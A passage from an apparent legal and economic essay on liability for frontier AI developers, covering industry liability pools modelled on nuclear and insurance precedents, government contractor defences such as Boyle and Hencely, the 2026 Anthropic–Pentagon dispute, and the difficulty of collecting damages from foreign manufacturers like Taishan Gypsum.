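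INPO can't close a plant, but it can put pressure on the owner. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, its reviewers repeatedly found that managers were not enforcing safety standards. INPO eventually convened an industry panel, and the panel's harsh criticism led the owner's board to push the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted, and safety improved.

Unplanned shutdowns became less common nationwide after 1979, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit, but also point to stricter government oversight, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and pricing schemes that rewarded reliable plants.

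The liability pool's role in this is harder to establish. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made operators realise they were insuring one another. But Congress had added the retrospective premiums in 1975, and operators set up INPO only after the accident, which cost the pool nothing. Taylor and Wolak put more weight on the fear that another accident would turn the public against every plant. As one chief executive told the others, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

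If shared reputation was the main cause, AI developers may already have a similar reason to watch each other. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt every frontier developer. But Taylor and Wolak point out that banks did not restrain each other before the 2008 crisis, partly because people regard finance as essential and won't give it up after a scandal. People might come to see AI the same way.

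Nuclear operators also had less to gain from taking risks. Government agencies regulated their revenue, and a utility could not win the whole electricity market by running its reactor carelessly.

### When an insurance company fails

State guaranty funds, which Friedman takes as his model, have paid out many times. Bohn and Hall explain in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* (1999) that an insurer must belong to a state's fund to get a licence there. When a member fails, the fund pays the failed insurer's policyholders and collects the shortfall from the surviving insurers. Each survivor's share depends on how much insurance it sells in the state, not on its risk of failing. Most states limit the charge to 2 percent of a company's annual premiums, and many let insurers recover part of it through lower taxes.

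The funds give policyholders less reason to care whether an insurer is sound. A company close to failure can therefore raise cash by selling many policies, perhaps at a loss, and hope to survive until the claims arrive. Bohn and Hall studied property and casualty insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995, and found that their premium income had grown unusually fast beforehand. It grew faster in types of insurance where claims take years to arrive, which are the most useful to a company that needs cash now. Closing a failed insurer cost about as much as all the assets it had owned before it failed, three or four times the equivalent cost for a bank.

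Bohn and Hall don't claim to have proved that the funds caused this behaviour, since a desperate company might have gambled anyway. *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem* (Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan, 1996) compared life insurers in states with different rules on who pays for failures. Where taxpayers did not bear the cost, insurers had less overall stock market risk. They held more risky assets, but also more capital to absorb losses. That fits Friedman's expectation that companies will restrain each other when they have to pay, although states differ in other ways too. Neither study follows the same insurers before and after a fund was created, which would be a better test.

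Friedman's pool avoids some of the funds' weaknesses by charging riskier members more. Losing discipline from customers would also matter less in AI, because many victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers with no influence over the developer, whereas an insurer's policyholders choose the company and can leave it.

Guaranty funds are weaker evidence that companies in a pool will monitor each other. State regulators monitor the insurers, and the fund takes over only after one has failed. Companies in a pool may prefer to leave monitoring to others, particularly if each pays only a small part of the bill. With three or four frontier developers, each share would be much larger, so each might have more reason to monitor the others.

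### Mutual clubs

Shipowners have insured one another through mutual clubs since the nineteenth century. The members own the club, and if claims exceed premiums, it can ask them for more money. A badly maintained ship can therefore cost its owner's competitors money, so clubs inspect ships and can refuse to insure them. The clubs' effect on accidents is hard to measure because they insure most of the world's ocean-going ships, so there are few similar owners outside them to compare with members.

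Trout and colleagues judge that mutual insurers in general have the best record of combining effective private safety rules with lasting financial protection, and recommend one for frontier developers. Their main example is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the nuclear industry owns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each site to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up and repairing the plant itself, and only this mutual provides it.

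Unlike a guaranty fund, a mutual can inspect members before anything goes wrong, charge careless ones more and turn the worst away. But a developer that could legally operate without cover might leave the mutual and keep racing, so the threat of expulsion would work only if the law required membership.

### What a pool changes in a race

The earlier example of the $50 billion accident shows which incentives a pool would change. Suppose three developers are about to release systems that each have a 4 percent chance of causing such an accident, and each developer could pay up to $25 billion in damages. Testing a system costs $500 million and cuts the risk to 1 percent. A developer that tests alone also loses $2 billion in expected winnings, but if all three test, none falls behind.

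| | No pool | Friedman's pool |
|---|---|---|
| Damages a developer saves by testing alone | $750 million | $750 million |
| Damages each developer saves if all three test | $750 million | $1.5 billion |
| Gain from secretly breaking an agreement to test | $1.75 billion | $1.75 billion |

The pool doesn't change what a developer saves by testing alone, because the developer would still have to pay its full $25 billion before the others paid anything. The other two would then owe $12.5 billion each, so an agreement that all three will test is worth $1 billion to each company after the cost of testing, instead of $250 million. But a company that breaks the agreement gains as much as before, since the pool doesn't reduce the gain from finishing first.

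Charging riskier companies more would help only slightly. If the formula measured risk perfectly, a company that skipped the test while its rivals took it would owe four fifths of the excess from a rival's accident instead of half. That would cost it an expected $150 million, compared with the $1.75 billion it gains by skipping the test. The measures Friedman suggests are computing power, model size and revenue, which would not raise the company's share at all because they are the same whether or not it tests.

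Monitoring would also be harder than in the nuclear industry. If one company tests alone, its two rivals together save $750 million in expected damages, but they also gain $2 billion in expected winnings because testing slows the company down. The rivals would have a reason to call its system unsafe even if it was safe, and the company would have a reason to ignore them. Developers would also be reluctant to show rivals their unreleased models. An independent inspector that reported privately to each company, as INPO does, could avoid some of these problems.

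Sharing safety tools would be easier, but Gan's model suggests that developers would use part of the added safety to go faster.

### A disaster that empties the pool

Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The three companies in the example could pay only $75 billion between them. A catastrophe might also reduce that amount, because the companies' value depends on confidence in AI. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a wider market crash.

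If one disaster takes all the assets of every pool member, a developer loses the same amount whether it or its rival causes the disaster. The payments then cancel out in Tan's model, as they did when leader and follower split the damages equally, so liability no longer discourages going first.

Members could still slow the race if they used the pool to restrain whoever was ahead. Capping what the other members owe would also slow it. With the earlier numbers, if the leader paid 100 and the follower at most 20, a player would deploy only once the system was worth 32.5, instead of 12.5 when both pay 100. But a lower cap would leave less money for victims and give members less reason to watch each other.

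Money from outside the industry could cover part of the gap. Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens. This money would be available even if the developers had collapsed, but it is expensive, and such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover. Trout and colleagues also propose a layer of government cover above the industry's own, citing the Price-Anderson Act as a precedent. For the largest accidents, though, that Act leaves the amount to Congress and does not specify where the money would come from.

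### Outsiders and antitrust law

Congress could copy the guaranty funds and make membership a condition of selling frontier AI in the United States. A foreign developer that sold nothing there could stay out, and would neither pay for members' disasters nor accept their inspections. Members would be less willing to slow each other down, because the outsider might overtake them. Having to share the industry's liabilities from the first day might also discourage new American companies from entering. That could make the race safer, since Gan finds that fewer competitors mean less risk, but it would also protect existing companies from competition.

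Antitrust law could prevent some of the cooperation that the pool is meant to encourage. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but he suggests adding an explicit exemption. Companies could defend a shared safety tool or a common audit more easily than an agreement to delay their launches. Chatbot subscribers have already sued several developers over their leaders' public support for slowing down. An exemption that covered only tools and audits would leave out agreements about timing, which would do the most to reduce the advantage of finishing first.

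## Court decisions: contractors who worked for the government

A developer that works for the United States government may avoid paying for disasters it causes, because American courts protect contractors from some lawsuits over work that the government told them to do. If officials came to treat frontier AI as a national race, developers would have a reason to claim this protection. But the protection depends on specific instructions from the government, and a company that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells everyone else has received very few.

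### Dikes on the Missouri

The Supreme Court established the older of the two main defences in *Yearsley v. Ross Const Co* (1940). A construction company built dikes in the Missouri River to improve navigation, and the diverted current washed away about 95 acres of the plaintiffs' land. The government had authorised and directed the work under an act of Congress. The court held that if Congress had the power to authorise the project, the company was not liable "for executing its will". A contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its authority, or if the government had no valid authority to give.

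The landowners could still sue the government for the value of any property it had taken, but victims of an AI disaster might have no claim against it. Nobody can sue the United States for damages without its consent, and the Federal Tort Claims Act, which gives consent for many injuries, excludes claims over officials' policy judgments. If officials had decided that a dangerous system was worth using, the victims might have no right to damages from either the developer or the government.

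*Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1* (2026), a survey by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes *GEO Group v. Menocal*, in which immigration detainees sued a private detention company that made them clean common areas under threat of solitary confinement. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability and doesn't give a contractor immunity from being sued. A contractor that loses the *Yearsley* argument before trial therefore usually has to go through the trial before it can appeal, which gives it more reason to settle.

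### An escape hatch that opened outward

The other defence comes from the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia but couldn't get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court threw it out. The Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to four, that federal law could bar such a claim, but asked the appeals court to clarify whether a reasonable jury could have rejected the defence on the evidence.

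No statute gave contractors this protection. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, derived it from the rule that people can't sue the government over policy judgments. Choosing a military design often means trading safety for effectiveness in combat. Scalia reasoned that if victims could sue manufacturers over that choice, manufacturers would raise their prices, and the government would pay for a decision that nobody could sue it over directly.

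Under *Boyle*, a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions ensure that a government official considered the disputed feature. Without the third, a supplier might hide a danger for fear of losing the contract.

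Scalia gave examples of purchases that would not qualify. If an official orders standard helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open. If it orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can add a safety feature that state law requires and still fulfil the contract. But he thought civilians should not be able to use state law to challenge the noise of jet engines the government had chosen for its fighter planes. The defence can therefore defeat claims by bystanders as well as by soldiers.

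The third condition covers only dangers that the supplier knows about, which could discourage testing. In the earlier example, a developer could spend $500 million on tests that would cut its expected damages by $1.5 billion. If it were confident of winning under *Boyle*, the tests would save it nothing, and it would have to report any flaw they revealed to keep the defence. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that the defence would protect a contractor that missed even a blatant or easily fixed defect, as long as the approved specifications were precise enough.

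### The bombing at Bagram

In the Supreme Court case *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a contractor sought protection from liability for conduct the army had not ordered. Fluor worked at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where the army required contractors to hire Afghans whenever possible. One of Fluor's subcontractors hired Ahmad Nayeb, whom the army had approved despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. In 2016 he set off a suicide bomb on the base, killing five people and wounding 17.

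Army investigators put most of the blame on Fluor. Its supervisors had let Nayeb borrow tools that he didn't need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb. Base rules required Fluor to escort him outside his work site, but on the day of the attack he went undetected for nearly an hour. Winston Hencely, a soldier, confronted Nayeb and suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. He sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

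A federal appeals court rejected the claim. It held that federal law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims against contractors who took part in combat activities under military command, even if they had disobeyed the military's instructions. On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor when the government told it to do the very thing the victim complains of. The army had told Fluor to hire Afghans but not to leave Nayeb unsupervised, so Fluor could have obeyed both the army and state law. The ruling allows Hencely's case to continue but doesn't decide whether Fluor was negligent.

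Fluor and the government also argued that the Constitution bars such lawsuits because it gives only the federal government the power to wage war. Thomas cited a Second World War case in which the court let Pennsylvania enforce its milk prices against a company supplying an army base. Congress can protect contractors by statute, as it has done for companies that carried out atomic weapons tests, but it had not protected Fluor.

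Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. Fluor planned to defend itself by blaming the military, so a jury might have to judge the decision to let a former Taliban member onto the base. Alito warned that the trial could require sensitive documents and testimony from commanders, and that the court might even have to apply Afghan law. He added that Fluor might owe all of Hencely's compensation even if the army was partly at fault, because South Carolina may apply joint and several liability and the army is immune. A developer could likewise have to pay for the Pentagon's mistakes as well as its own.

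A developer that asked for protection only because it was racing China would have a weaker case than Fluor, which was working on a base under attack. Alito's dissent would not help the developer much, because his argument concerned military decisions about how to fight a war. He did not claim that the Constitution bars every lawsuit connected with a war zone.

Some contractors' lawyers think the majority misread *Boyle*. Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* argues that *Boyle* also protects a company when officials reviewed and approved its plans but didn't dictate them. That seems right for equipment the government buys. Scalia refused to make the defence depend on who designed the equipment, because an official who approves a contractor's design may still be making a policy judgment. An AI company could therefore write the specifications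 for a military model itself and keep the defence, as long as the Pentagon really considered the dangerous feature, though Brennan feared that courts would accept approval given without real review.

### What the Pentagon has bought

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI reached agreements worth up to the same amount around the same time. The Pentagon was buying access to technology these companies had developed mainly for commercial customers.

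Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a court opinion's account of the dispute over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic refused such a term on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

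The government used two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

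Meanwhile the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reported the first wide deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

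These lawsuits are about government purchasing, not damages, but they show that Anthropic decided how Claude worked. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate the design to stop Claude from doing things the Pentagon considered authorised. The Pentagon could fear this only because Anthropic controlled the design. In *Boyle*, by contrast, the defence depended entirely on the government's approval of the design.

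The dispute may also make developers less cautious. Anthropic lost military business because it insisted on a restriction, much as a developer that stops to test may lose a prize. To deter developers from taking risks, damages would have to outweigh the loss of contracts as well.

### From a stock model to a government project

A commercial model that the Pentagon buys without changes resembles the helicopter ordered by model number. Suppose the model has poor security, and an intruder uses it to obtain the addresses of soldiers' families. No official chose that weakness, and the developer could have fixed it without breaking its contract, so *Boyle* should not protect the developer. An "any lawful use" clause would not change this, because it covers how the Pentagon may use the model and leaves the design to the developer.

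The developer is better protected if the Pentagon orders the change that causes the harm. Suppose officials approve a detailed list of cyberattacks that a special version of the model must carry out, and the developer warns them that the model may damage civilian networks. If the model then disables a hospital's computers during an authorised operation, the hospital would be suing over a feature that the government knowingly chose. It would probably lose, like the people living near the noisy fighter planes. The developer would still be liable for careless flaws in parts of the model that the Pentagon had not considered.

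Developers would find it harder to use *Boyle* for unexpected behaviour, which is what many people fear most from AI. Engineers train a model and then test how it behaves, but they can't specify every response in advance. The defence should fail if the specifications prohibited what the model did, because the model did not conform to them. It should also fail if they didn't mention the behaviour, because no official approved it. Requiring a certain score on a safety test would not solve the problem, because the developer would still decide how to reach that score, as in *Boyle*'s example of an air conditioner ordered by its cooling capacity.

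Skubisz-Gonzalez writes in *Has the law of products liability kept up* that the same difficulty arises with other new military technology. The Army planned to judge a mixed-reality headset entirely by whether soldiers accepted it, but government auditors found that the product description included no measure of acceptance. Without one, a manufacturer can hardly prove that it met the Army's specification.

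The developer would have the most protection if the government directed the training. Suppose Congress authorises a national AI project, and officials set the training methods and launch date and order the developer to proceed without a particular test. Victims could hardly hold the developer liable for skipping that test, because under *Yearsley* it was carrying out the government's decision. A general instruction to beat China would not be enough, since the developer could follow it and still run the test. If the government set only a tight deadline, the developer would have to show that it could not have met the deadline while taking reasonable care.

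A national project could therefore remove liability for haste, the part of liability that matters most in a race. Officials would decide how fast to go, and they might be under as much pressure to win as the company is.

Court decisions that protect government contractors should not protect a developer that sells a public version of the same model. Suppose a criminal uses the public version to attack a water system. Even if the developer first trained the model for the Pentagon, the contract would not have stopped it from adding safeguards to the public version. If the criminal had instead used the Pentagon's own copy, stolen from the developer's servers, the developer could argue that the government had ordered it to remove the safeguards, but that order would not excuse careless storage.

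A defence that covers only some of a developer's risks may not change how the developer behaves. Suppose a quarter of the expected harm in the testing example comes from features that the government ordered, and testing reduces all the risks by the same proportion. The defence would then reduce what the developer saves by testing from $1.5 billion to $1.125 billion, which is still more than the cost of testing. A developer with no rivals would stop testing only if the defence covered more than two thirds of the expected harm.

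Courts also disagree about whether *Boyle* applies to work for civilian agencies. The Wiley Rein survey reports that three federal appeals courts have extended it to civilian contracts, while the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, has generally limited it to military equipment. The survey mentions no case about an AI model, and no developer appears to have raised *Yearsley* or *Boyle* as a defence to a claim over one.

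### Protection by statute

Congress has created broader protection than the courts have. Under section 707 of the Defense Production Act, nobody is liable for damages "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A company does not have to show that it followed precise specifications or warned anyone. If the government used the Act to make a developer supply a model without its usual safeguards, the developer would have a strong argument that it was not liable for any resulting harm. But Justice Department lawyers have argued that the section protects a supplier only from claims by other customers whose orders it had to delay. The Supreme Court left that question open in 1996.

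The SAFETY Act of 2002 covers technology that the Department of Homeland Security has approved for use against terrorism. The department decides how much insurance the seller must carry, and the seller's liability after a terrorist attack can't exceed that amount. For some products the department also issues a certificate, which creates a presumption that the seller can use the government contractor defence, even for sales to private customers. A victim can overcome the presumption by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when applying to the department.

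A developer might obtain this protection for an AI system that detects attacks. But the Act applies only when people have used the technology to defend against or respond to an act of terrorism. It would not cover an accident, or an attack that a terrorist planned with the developer's chatbot. Where the Act did apply, it could greatly weaken deterrence. If the required insurance were $1 billion, testing would reduce the expected damages in the $50 billion example by only $30 million.

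Under Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, the developer remains liable, but the government can promise in advance to reimburse it for losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" that exceed its insurance. Victims can therefore collect from a developer that couldn't otherwise afford to pay. The standard contract clause covers losses caused by ordinary carelessness, but not those caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith by the developer's senior officials.

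A government promise to cover damages above a set amount could make a rich developer behave like one that can't pay a large judgment. If the developer and its insurers paid only the first $5 billion of a $50 billion accident, they would have no more reason to pay for testing than a firm with $5 billion in assets. The government could restore the incentive by making testing a condition of the promise, but officials would then have to know which tests were worth requiring, as a regulator would.

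Congress could also write a rule specifically for AI or for military contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists several options after *Hencely*, including protecting all combat contractors or only those following specific commands. The narrower option would keep developers liable for choices the government left to them.

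### Who paid for Agent Orange

During the Vietnam War, American forces sprayed forests with Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin, a toxic chemical. Chemical companies made it to the military's specifications, and the Defense Production Act gave them little freedom to refuse the contracts. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses could not sue the government, because the Supreme Court had long barred soldiers' claims for injuries connected with their service. They sued the manufacturers instead, who settled for $180 million in 1984, four years before *Boyle*.

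Two of the smaller manufacturers then asked the government to reimburse their contributions to the settlement, about $18.8 million for Hercules and $3.1 million for William T. Thompson. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused by six votes to two. The companies' contracts contained no promise of reimbursement, and the court would not infer one, partly because federal law generally forbids officials to make open-ended promises of money that Congress has not approved. Congress had allowed exceptions, such as agreements under Public Law 85-804, but the companies had no such agreement. The court added that the Defense Production Act could protect a company from liability but did not entitle it to reimbursement if it paid anyway.

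The manufacturers did better when they fought claims in court than when they settled. Some veterans fell ill too late to receive anything from the settlement and brought new lawsuits, but in 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that *Boyle* barred their claims. Those veterans had to rely on disability benefits, which Congress had made easier to obtain in 1991 by letting the government presume that Agent Orange had caused certain diseases. The companies therefore paid for the early claims, while taxpayers and the veterans bore most of the cost of the later ones.

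A developer working for the Pentagon today would know about *Boyle*, so it would have less reason to settle than the herbicide makers had in 1984, but it could still face a long trial before an appeals court considered its defence. The safest course would be to get a written promise of reimbursement before starting work, as Miller & Chevalier advise contractors to do for unusually hazardous risks.

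### Would developers refuse the work?

The main argument for immunity is that the government needs dangerous equipment and companies may not supply it if they have to pay for the harm it causes. Scalia thought that contractors facing liability would decline to build the government's design or charge more for it. Alito worried that contractors in a war zone would hesitate to follow military orders while they considered what a jury might decide years later. Miller & Chevalier's advice to contractors after *Hencely* includes refusing work they consider too risky.

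Brennan objected that if contractors can pass nearly all their legal costs to the government, as the majority assumed, the threat of a lawsuit should hardly affect what they do. He also thought that lawsuits would frighten a large company less easily than an individual official, and that the company had more to gain from the work. In his view, immunity would deprive victims of compensation without doing much to help the government function.

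The events of 2026 give Brennan some support. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms because of how the military might use Claude, and fear of damages doesn't appear in public accounts of the dispute. The Pentagon found other suppliers within months. Several frontier developers compete for its contracts, so one company's refusal is unlikely to leave the military without a model, although the replacement may be less capable. Liability could still deter all the developers from an exceptionally dangerous project, since each would face similar damages.

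For a project like that, reimbursement seems better than immunity. Both would let the government get its system, but with reimbursement victims would be compensated, and the cost would appear in the budget of the government that chose the risk. Developers could still have some reason to be careful if they had to pay a substantial part of any loss caused by their own negligence. Immunity would be easier to justify for harm from a feature that officials had knowingly ordered and the developer had no choice about.

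## Court record: collecting from foreign manufacturers

A contractor must still argue in court for any legal protection based on its work for the Pentagon, while a foreign developer may simply not appear. Warnings that liability will shift dangerous work to firms that courts can't force to pay often refer to China, and plaintiffs in American courts have already spent a decade trying to collect damages from a Chinese manufacturer.

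### Getting a foreign company into court

A court can't award damages against a company unless it has jurisdiction, or legal authority, over it. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) considered whether New Jersey's courts had jurisdiction over an English company whose metal-shearing machine had injured a man's hand there. The company sold its machines through an American distributor and sent officials to trade shows in several states, but not in New Jersey, where at most four of its machines had ended up. The company won six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro*, though the six did not agree on why. Four thought a manufacturer had to aim its business at the particular state. The other two thought only that so few sales were not enough, and asked what aiming at a state would mean for a company that sells to the whole world from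 a website.

The court was more generous to victims in *Ford v. Montana* (2021). Ford had designed, built and first sold the two cars outside the states where they crashed. The justices ruled unanimously that the victims could sue in those states because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models there. A foreign developer with many paying customers in a state could probably be sued there too, even if its model hurt somebody who was not a customer.

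A developer with only a handful of users in each state could still argue that it had not targeted any one state. In such cases, a federal procedural rule lets courts consider a foreign company's dealings with the country as a whole, but only when the claim arises under federal law, and tort claims normally arise under state law.

A company owned by a foreign government may also be immune under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which bars most lawsuits but makes exceptions for wrongful acts inside the United States and for commercial activity connected with the United States. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that a company qualifies for this immunity only if the government itself owns most of its shares, so subsidiaries of a state-owned company do not qualify. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI have mostly private owners, and even a state-owned developer would be engaging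 in commercial activity if it sold access to Americans. Immunity would matter more if a government laboratory had built the model, or if victims had to pursue a state-owned parent company to collect damages.

### The drywall lawsuits

Between 2004 and 2006, a housing boom and two hurricanes left American builders short of drywall, the gypsum board that lines interior walls, so they imported it from China. Some of it contained too much sulphur. It gave off a foul smell and corroded copper wiring and the silver contacts in switches, so appliances broke down. In June 2009 a judicial panel sent all the federal lawsuits to Judge Eldon Fallon of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in New Orleans. His order in *In re: Chinese-Manufactured Drywall Products Liability Litigation* (2020) describes how differently the two main groups of manufacturers responded.

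Knauf, a German group whose Chinese subsidiary had made some of the boards, appeared in court the following month. It lost a test case over one family's house, with damages of $164,000, and then began a pilot programme to repair about 50 homes. In December 2011 it agreed to settle almost all the claims over its drywall, at an estimated cost of $1.1 billion.

Taishan Gypsum, a company in Shandong province, did not respond. Fallon entered a default judgment, which a court can give against a defendant that fails to appear, and in May 2010 he ordered Taishan to pay $2.6 million for damage to seven homes. On the last day for an appeal, the company appeared and argued that the court had no jurisdiction.

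That argument took four years to resolve. Thirteen lawyers flew to Hong Kong to question Taishan's witnesses, but the interpreters disagreed so much that Fallon had to go there to supervise a second attempt. He found that Taishan had sought out American business, negotiated the sales and put American markings on its boards. Two panels of appeals court judges upheld his ruling in 2014.

Taishan's top managers then decided to "just walk away" and dismissed their lawyers, as Fallon recounted at a 2015 hearing in the same court. When the company missed a July 2014 hearing about its assets, Fallon held it in contempt. Claims Journal (2014) put the penalties and legal fees at only $55,000, but he also banned Taishan and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until Taishan took part in the case. Any of these companies that broke the ban would forfeit a quarter of its profits for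 the year.

At a February 2015 hearing on damages for thousands of homes, Fallon asked whether anyone was there for the defendants. A lawyer for one of Taishan's affiliates came forward and asked for more time. Taishan paid the original judgment the next month, almost five years late. It fought the remaining claims until 2019, when it agreed to pay $248 million, and Fallon approved that settlement in January 2020. According to Global Gypsum, Taishan paid up to $27.7 million more under a separate agreement with as many as 498 Florida plaintiffs.

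The court's final judgment (2020) shows that lawyers' fees and costs took about $50 million of the main settlement. That left at most $50,000 on average for each of the 3,948 known claimants. Knauf had paid for complete repairs, and several of Taishan's victims objected that they were getting far less.

### What made Taishan pay

Taishan had defied the first judgment, for $2.6 million, so a $55,000 penalty was unlikely to frighten it. It faced two larger threats in the months before it returned to court. The ban of July 2014 put its affiliates' American business at risk, and in September Fallon certified a class action that expanded the dispute from seven homes to thousands. He could have set damages for the thousands of homes without hearing from Taishan. The company paid to get out of contempt and take part in future hearings, according to the Associated Press' *Order Outlines $3.2 Million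 Payments In Chinese Drywall Case*.

It is hard to say which threat mattered more. In March 2015 the court noted that neither Taishan nor its parent companies had shown they were obeying the ban, and ordered an inquiry into how closely the companies were connected. Law360's *Taishan Pays $2.7M Judgment, Fights US Assets Discovery* reports that Taishan resisted attempts to trace its American assets even after paying the judgment.

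The parent companies probably had more to lose than Taishan. Global Gypsum reported in 2014 that the building-materials company BNBM owned 65 percent of Taishan, and that a larger company, CNBM, owned 45.2 percent of BNBM. Fallon dismissed the state-owned group at the top of the chain in 2016, finding that it was immune and had not itself made or sold drywall in the United States. But in 2017 he ruled that he had jurisdiction over BNBM and CNBM, and their appeal was still pending when Taishan settled. The settlement released all of these companies and the Chinese agency that supervises state-owned firms. BNBM's shares rose on the news, according to Yicai Global's *China's BNBM Pays USD248 Million to End Decade-Long Dispute*.

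The homeowners had strong reasons to accept less than they had lost. Fallon warned that even if they won at trial, there was "absolutely no guarantee of solvency and collectability". Taishan had few or no assets in the United States, which has no treaty with China on enforcing judgments. British and Canadian courts regularly enforce American judgments under their own law without such a treaty, but Chinese courts have done so only occasionally. Many foreign courts also refuse to enforce punitive damages, so the extra damages that Weil proposes for near-catastrophes would be the hardest part of a judgment to collect abroad.

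Delay further reduced the real cost to Taishan. Yicai Global reported that the plaintiffs had claimed about $350 million. At 5 percent interest, $248 million paid after ten years is equivalent to $152 million paid immediately, which is 43 percent of the claim.

In the earlier example of the $50 billion accident, a developer that expected to pay 43 percent of the damages would save about $650 million by testing, instead of $1.5 billion. Without a prize at stake, it would still spend the $500 million on testing. But if it also thought there was only an even chance it would have to pay anything, testing would save it about $330 million, so it would skip the test.

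### Selling access or publishing weights

A foreign developer that sells access to its model has American customers, which helps a court establish jurisdiction, and American sales that a ban would end. A developer that only publishes weights has no American customers or sales. It usually posts the files on another company's website and may never learn who downloads them. Under the stricter view in *Nicastro*, offering a model to the whole world may not count as targeting any state. A ban on doing business would have little effect on such a developer, and it could not recall copies already downloaded.

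Some Chinese developers offer a model for download and also sell access to it. If a downloaded copy hurt someone in a state where the developer sells access, the victim could use the reasoning in *Ford* to argue that the injury was related to those sales. The developer would reply that it had earned nothing from that copy.

| The foreign developer | With American assets | Without American assets |
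|---|---|---|
| Sells access in the United States | A court can probably hear the case and seize the assets | A court can probably hear the case, but can threaten little except future sales |
| Only publishes weights | A court may lack jurisdiction, but could seize assets if it had it | A court may lack jurisdiction and would find little to seize |

The threat of a ban also deters a developer only up to the value of its American business. If that business is worth $2 billion and the developer has no other assets a court can reach, it would abandon the business rather than pay a $50 billion judgment. Testing would then protect only $60 million of its money, and it would behave like a thinly capitalised firm even if it were rich at home. A ban that extends to affiliates, as Taishan's did, gives a court more leverage over a conglomerate such as Alibaba than over a company that only does AI.

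Victims of an AI system may need the developer's logs and test results. These would be harder to get than the evidence in the drywall cases, where homeowners had the boards in their walls. Even there, the settlement cut claims by 80 percent when too little evidence linked the boards to Taishan. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to get government approval before giving foreign courts data stored in China.

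### What the AI LEAD Act would change

Under the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before it could make an AI system available there. A developer that failed to do so could not deploy any AI system in the country, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce that ban.

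This would save victims time and money. A lawyer for the drywall homeowners told Fallon that delivering the papers in the first Taishan case had cost more than $200,000. But Taishan ignored the papers after receiving them. The bill doesn't require a foreign developer to keep assets or insurance in the United States, so it would not by itself make a judgment easier to collect.

The bill could help more with jurisdiction. It would let victims sue under federal law, so they could use the procedural rule that counts a company's dealings with the whole country. A developer that sold a little in every state could no longer rely on the argument that succeeded in *Nicastro*.

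The bill's wording leaves some doubt about developers that only publish weights. They would probably have to appoint an agent, because they make a system "available". But the penalty is a ban on deploying, and the bill defines a deployer as someone who uses or operates a system. A company that posts files for others to run could argue that it does neither.

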